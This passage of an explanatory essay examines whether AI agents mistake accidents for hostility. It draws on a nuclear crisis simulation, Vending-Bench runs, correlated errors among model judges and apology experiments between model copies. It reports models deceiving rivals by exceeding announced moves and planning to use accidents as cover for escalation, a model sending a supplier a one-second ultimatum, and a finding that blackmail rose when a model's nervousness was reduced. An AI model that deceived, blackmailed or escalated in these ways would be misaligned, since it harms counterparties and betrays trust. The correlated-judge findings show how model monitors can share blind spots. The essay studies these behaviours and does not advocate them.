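Payne writes that the models misinterpreted these accidents, but the reasoning he quotes comes from the models that had them. One wrote that its rival might see the accident as part of a calculated strategy, and planned to use this as cover for a deliberate escalation. GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and saw this as an opportunity. These models evidently expected others to read accidents as deliberate, but the quotes don't show that the rivals did.

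The two most dramatic accidents can't show this either, because both happened on the last turn of the game and the rival had no chance to respond. In each, GPT-5.2 chose a move short of all-out nuclear war, and the accident escalated it to all-out nuclear war.

Even a rival that called an accident a betrayal might have been repeating the program's description of it. The program listed each leader's "significant past deceptions", which were nuclear moves that went far beyond what the leader had announced. Large accidents would presumably have been listed along with real deceptions. Ordinary moves disappeared from a leader's record of its rival after five turns, but moves on this list could stay for more than ten. Payne designed the list to imitate how people remember betrayals, so he built some of the human tendency into the game.

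The briefings gave the leaders reason to suspect hostile intent even without a hostile attribution bias. In one scenario, each leader read that its rival was preparing a massive nuclear strike and might launch within hours.

The scoring also gave leaders a reason to retaliate whatever they thought had happened. The side that escalated further usually gained territory, so a leader who forgave an accident could lose territory. No leader chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. This may be because they thought badly of their rivals, or because concessions didn't help them win.

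### What the leaders thought of each other

Some of the leaders' private reasoning contains judgements about intent, both hostile and charitable. In one game, Claude repeatedly did more than it had announced, which Payne considers a deliberate strategy. GPT-5.2, which lost the game decisively, concluded that Claude either misjudged how others would see its moves or couldn't control them. On Payne's reading, this is the opposite of hostile attribution, because GPT-5.2 mistook a deliberate act for something closer to an accident.

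In another case, a model considered whether its rival's mismatched announcements came from deception or poor impulse control, and concluded that "we should assume the former". This is "better safe than sorry" reasoning. But since the model had also written down the innocent explanation, it may have chosen to act as if its rival were deceitful without thinking that this was more likely. McKay and Efferson distinguish this kind of cautious action from a biased belief.

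The leaders also predicted their rivals' moves each turn, which roughly measures how aggressive they expected their rivals to be. Payne scored the moves on a scale where conventional war counts for at most 100 and all-out nuclear war for 1,000. On average, GPT-5.2's predictions were 43 points too low, Claude's were 6 points too high, and Gemini's were 55 points too high. Only Gemini clearly expected too much aggression, which Payne suggests may explain why it responded so aggressively.

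These figures concern what the rivals did, not why they did it, and the models faced different mixes of rivals and scenarios. Still, one model expected too little aggression and another expected too much, which would be surprising if AI systems in general had either a strong tendency to see threats or none at all.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed more under pressure than the other models' did. In games without a deadline, the highest level it reached was typically 175, which means moving nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it was typically 900, close to all-out war. In one of these games, it wrote that the threat to its survival and the lack of time could push its assessments "toward worst-case interpretations". That statement may not be accurate, and Payne doesn't test whether GPT-5.2 attributed worse intentions to its rivals when time was short. The games with deadlines also had different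 storylines, some of them more threatening, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

No people played the game, so it can't show whether the models were more suspicious than human leaders would have been. Payne cites an earlier comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Those models also didn't adequately account for differences between opponents, which is another reason not to assume that their aggression came from a view of the opponent's motives.

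### The vending machine runs again

The two runs from *Vending-Bench* are the clearest cases of a model treating a harmless party as hostile after it believed it had been wronged. In both, the model first got the facts wrong and then misjudged others' intentions.

The functional account can explain both accusations as fairly ordinary conclusions from false beliefs. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had closed its business, it would not have owed the daily fee, and if Claude 3.5 Haiku's goods had never arrived, its supplier might well have been a fraud.

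Suspicion can make sense when trusting a cheat does more harm than accusing an honest person. This is a weaker explanation for Haiku giving a supplier one second to pay, which looks like rage, because a deadline that short achieves nothing, however large the difference in harm.

But Backlund and Petersson recorded only Haiku's behaviour, and its own angry emails could have pushed it to this extreme whether or not it had an internal state that functions as anger.

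These are only anecdotes about two old models, but they are evidence against the simplest version of the emotional account, which holds that a system without an evolutionary history has no reason to see enemies where there are none. They can't show whether the cause was a mistaken inference or functional anger.

### Role, stakes and training

These studies don't establish that models are more suspicious as victims than as bystanders. The charitable models and the suspicious ones were different models, and most of the charitable ones were newer. The agents in the stag hunt also mostly went on cooperating, even though they lost points because of their partners. None of the studies tested whether the role matters by putting the same model in both positions with the same ambiguous act.

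Training probably matters, since models from different companies behaved differently in the same games. The part of training responsible is harder to identify. Payne suspects that OpenAI's post-training taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, but he notes that outsiders can't prove this. A single setting for caution also wouldn't explain everything models do. Developers can make a model refuse too many harmless requests, and it can still judge a stranger in a story charitably, because refusing doesn't require a view of anyone's motives.

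Under the functional account, an agent should become more suspicious if trusting an enemy harms it more than accusing a friend does, and after dealing with many hostile parties. These studies could have tested both predictions, but none varied either condition and then measured how much hostile intent the agent attributed to others. Huynh and colleagues changed the stakes, but scaled every outcome by the same factor. Leon and colleagues gave some of their personas a history of betrayal, but measured only what they said and did. Wu and Shi measured attributed intent carefully, and came closest to varying experience when they gave the employee a grudge. The grudge was evidence about the employee, however, and the model had no experience of its own to learn from.

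## Differences that remain if the functional account is right

If better experiments showed that unequal penalties or skewed experience can make an AI agent see malice in accidents, its suspicion could still last longer than a person's and appear in more places at once. It might also be easier to fix.

### How long suspicion lasts

Brans and Verduyn (2014), in *Intensity and Duration of Negative Emotions*, asked 408 first-year students in Belgium to recall a recent time when they were angry and say how long the feeling lasted before it first stopped. A few episodes lasted very long, so the researchers averaged the logarithms of the durations in seconds, which gave 9.12. If these are natural logarithms, a typical episode lasted about two and a half hours, and most lasted between 15 minutes and a day. Anger lasted longer when students brooded on what had happened, and less time when they tried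 to see it differently.

Verduyn and Lavrijsen (2014), in *Which emotions last longest and why*, asked 233 high school students similar questions. Half reported the time until the feeling first stopped, and half the time until they had fully recovered. The median for anger was 24 hours in the first group and 2 hours in the second. The second figure should be at least as long as the first, since nobody recovers fully before the feeling first stops. Only about 40 students in each group were asked about anger, and all relied on memory, so the safest conclusion is that anger usually fades within hours or about a day.

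A bias in a model's trained weights doesn't fade. A café manager who loses her temper may misjudge a cancellation an hour later, but she will probably be fairer the next day. If training has made a buying agent overestimate the likelihood of sabotage, it will keep misjudging cancellations until someone retrains it.

Trained weights are more like a person's lasting expectations about other people than like anger. The aggressive children Dodge studied had such expectations, so they presumably didn't become trusting whenever they calmed down. But people's expectations keep changing with experience, while a model's weights usually stay the same after release. Two years of punctual deliveries might lead even a suspicious manager to trust a supplier, but they will affect the agent only if it can read the delivery records.

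Suspicion that arises within a conversation is more like anger, though starting a new conversation can end it at once. But some agents keep notes between conversations, and a note that a supplier committed sabotage could work like a grudge that never fades.

Mistaken hostility is therefore likely to last longer in an agent than in a person if it comes from the agent's weights or notes, and to end sooner if it exists only in a conversation. This follows from how developers build agents, but no experiment described here has tested it.

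### The same mistake in many places

A manager who suspects sabotage can ask a colleague, who may be calmer and know different things. An AI buying agent could ask another AI system, but the two may make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with their most common answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

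effective votes = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the sentence set. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but the models still departed from the human majority together.

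Other researchers have found much the same in other tasks:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had made them.
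- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a vote among 15 models that got 84.3% of questions right. The best single model got 90.5%.
- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten model judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the style of prompt or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

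These studies mostly compare different models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) comes closer to comparing copies of one model. It measured how much the errors of an "auditor" and a "judge" overlapped across claims, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The overlap was 0.62 when both used the same model and 0.34 when the judge used a larger model from the same family. Using an auditor from a different family didn't reduce the overlap with the larger judge, which was 0.54.

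None of these studies is about hostile intent, but an example can show why their results matter here. Suppose the café chain's agent wrongly suspects 20% of honest suppliers who cancel, and the chain drops a supplier only if a second system agrees. If the second system had the same error rate but erred independently, the chain would drop 4% of these honest suppliers. If the two systems' errors had a correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's panel, it would drop about 10%. If the second system were an exact copy that always gave the same answer, it would drop all 20%.

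Two copies of the same model could also misread each other. For example, a buyer's agent might mistake a supplier's cancellation for sabotage and send a curt demand, which the supplier's agent then mistakes for bullying. A different model might have interpreted the demand less harshly and stopped the quarrel. But copies of a model that rarely infers hostility would share that tendency too, so correlation makes false alarms happen together without raising their average rate.

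That can be much worse for the person wrongly suspected. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% doesn't reflect error alone. Still, every chain's agent could drop an honest supplier whose messages happen to look suspicious, and he would have no buyer left to prove himself to.

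### Apologies between agents

People often correct a hostile interpretation by apologising or explaining. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when language models apologise to each other in a prisoner's dilemma with penalty points. In the standard version, two players who cooperate get 2 points each, and two who defect get 6 each. If only one defects, that player gets none and the other gets 10.

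The researchers told two copies of the same model what had supposedly happened in the last round. Each copy decided whether to apologise, in at most 30 words, and gave a reason. After seeing each other's messages, both chose whether to cooperate in the next round. In a second experiment, a copy that apologised could also offer compensation by taking on some of the other's penalty points.

In the most relevant cases, one copy had defected while its partner cooperated. The table shows how often the wronged partner cooperated after an apology.

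| Model | After an apology in the first experiment | After an apology with compensation in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 43% (6 of 14) |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 100% (29 of 29) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 100% (8 of 8) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 21% | 3% (1 of 30) |

The experiment can't show that an apology changed later cooperation, because the models chose when to apologise. Claude's partner cooperated 76% of the time after an apology and 46% of the time without one, but whatever made one copy apologise may also have made the other more cooperative. GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always apologised after defecting, so there were almost no cases without an apology for comparison. When both copies of Mistral had defected, a copy that apologised then cooperated 49% of the time, compared with 94% when it didn't apologise.

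Compensation looks more promising for Gemini. In the second experiment, its wronged partner cooperated all 8 times it received compensation, but only 4 of the 22 times it received just an apology. Claude showed the opposite pattern, with both copies cooperating in 3 of 14 cases with compensation and 9 of 16 without. These numbers are small, and again the models chose when to compensate.

Some of the failures look like misunderstandings. The researchers called the two choices Option A and Option B, and Claude sometimes described defecting as cooperation. In one exchange, both copies proposed to cooperate by choosing Option A, which meant defecting, and both then chose it. A partner running on another model might have noticed the mistake.

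An apology is evidence of good intent only if a well-meaning agent is more likely to send one than a hostile agent is. In the first experiment, when Mistral had no earlier history, it apologised every time one side exploited the other, whichever side was at fault, so the recipient could learn nothing about blame from the apology. If agents apologise this readily, the café chain's agent should give more weight to a photograph of the broken van than to an apology.

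Ufeoshi and colleagues also didn't ask the models what they thought of their partners, and there was no doubt about what either player had chosen. Their results suggest that words alone may be a poor way to repair relations between some agents, but they don't show whether an apology can undo a mistaken belief that an accident was deliberate.

### What holds an agent back

Someone who is sure a supplier cheated her may still do nothing, because she fears a fight or would feel guilty afterwards. These feelings can last long enough to affect what she does. In Brans and Verduyn's study, guilt lasted about as long as anger, and fear typically lasted about an hour.

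An agent without anger may also lack these restraints. For instance, reducing Claude Sonnet 4.5's nervousness made it more likely to use blackmail. But fear can also make people attack first, as Rocky may have done, so the absence of fear could make hostile acts either more or less likely.

A model that expresses regret may still defect. In the compensation experiment, Mistral apologised in all 30 cases in which its partner had exploited it, then defected in all 30. Exploited copies of GPT-5.5 defected in only 2 of 60 cases, compared with 59 of 60 for Mistral. Neither model had a body that anyone could hurt, so restraint evidently doesn't require a risk of injury. A player may also defect for reasons other than revenge, since defecting reduces its own penalty whatever the partner does.

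Developers could make an agent more restrained by including the loss from a dispute in its calculation. With a loss of 5 for cutting off an honest supplier and 100 for trusting a saboteur, the agent's threshold was 4.8%. If an unjustified accusation also led to a dispute with a loss of 20, the threshold would rise to 25/125, or 20%. A human manager might hold back out of dread of an argument, but an agent will take the extra loss into account only if its training or instructions include it.

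### Testing and retraining

Developers can examine an agent's suspicion far more thoroughly than anyone can examine a person's. They could show the café chain's agent 2,000 cancellations that they know were accidents, each in a new conversation so that one case doesn't affect the next, and count how often it suspects sabotage. If it does so 5% of the time, the margin of error is about one percentage point. A manager taking the same test would get bored long before the end or work out what it was for.

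Developers can change a model's threshold for inferring hostility or retrain it, then update every copy. Because the copies share errors, a faulty model does more damage, but one correction can reach everyone who uses it. This is the strongest reason to expect less mistaken hostility from AI agents than from people. However, it concerns what developers could do. The nearest evidence comes from detectors that wrongly flag harmless messages, and researchers have measured these false alarms but not eliminated them.

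Testing also requires cases where someone knows the truth, and selective feedback can hide it. Developers might ask another language model to label the doubtful cases, but Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as right when they make the same mistake. A suspicious judge could therefore mark a suspicious agent's false alarms as correct.

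A different kind of check may help more than another opinion. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), replacing one of seven model judges with a separate verification procedure raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points when the panel was split 4–3. For a cancelled delivery, the equivalent might be phoning the depot when the evidence is closely balanced.

Developers can't tell what caused an agent's false alarms just by counting them accurately. Raising the threshold would reduce them whatever the cause, but it isn't always the right fix. If developers weighted the penalties during training, they can convert the agent's scores back into probabilities, provided they know the weight. If the training data contained too much sabotage, they need to know how common sabotage is among real suppliers to correct for that. And if the estimates were accurate and the threshold was low because a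 single saboteur could close the cafés, raising it would leave the chain worse off.
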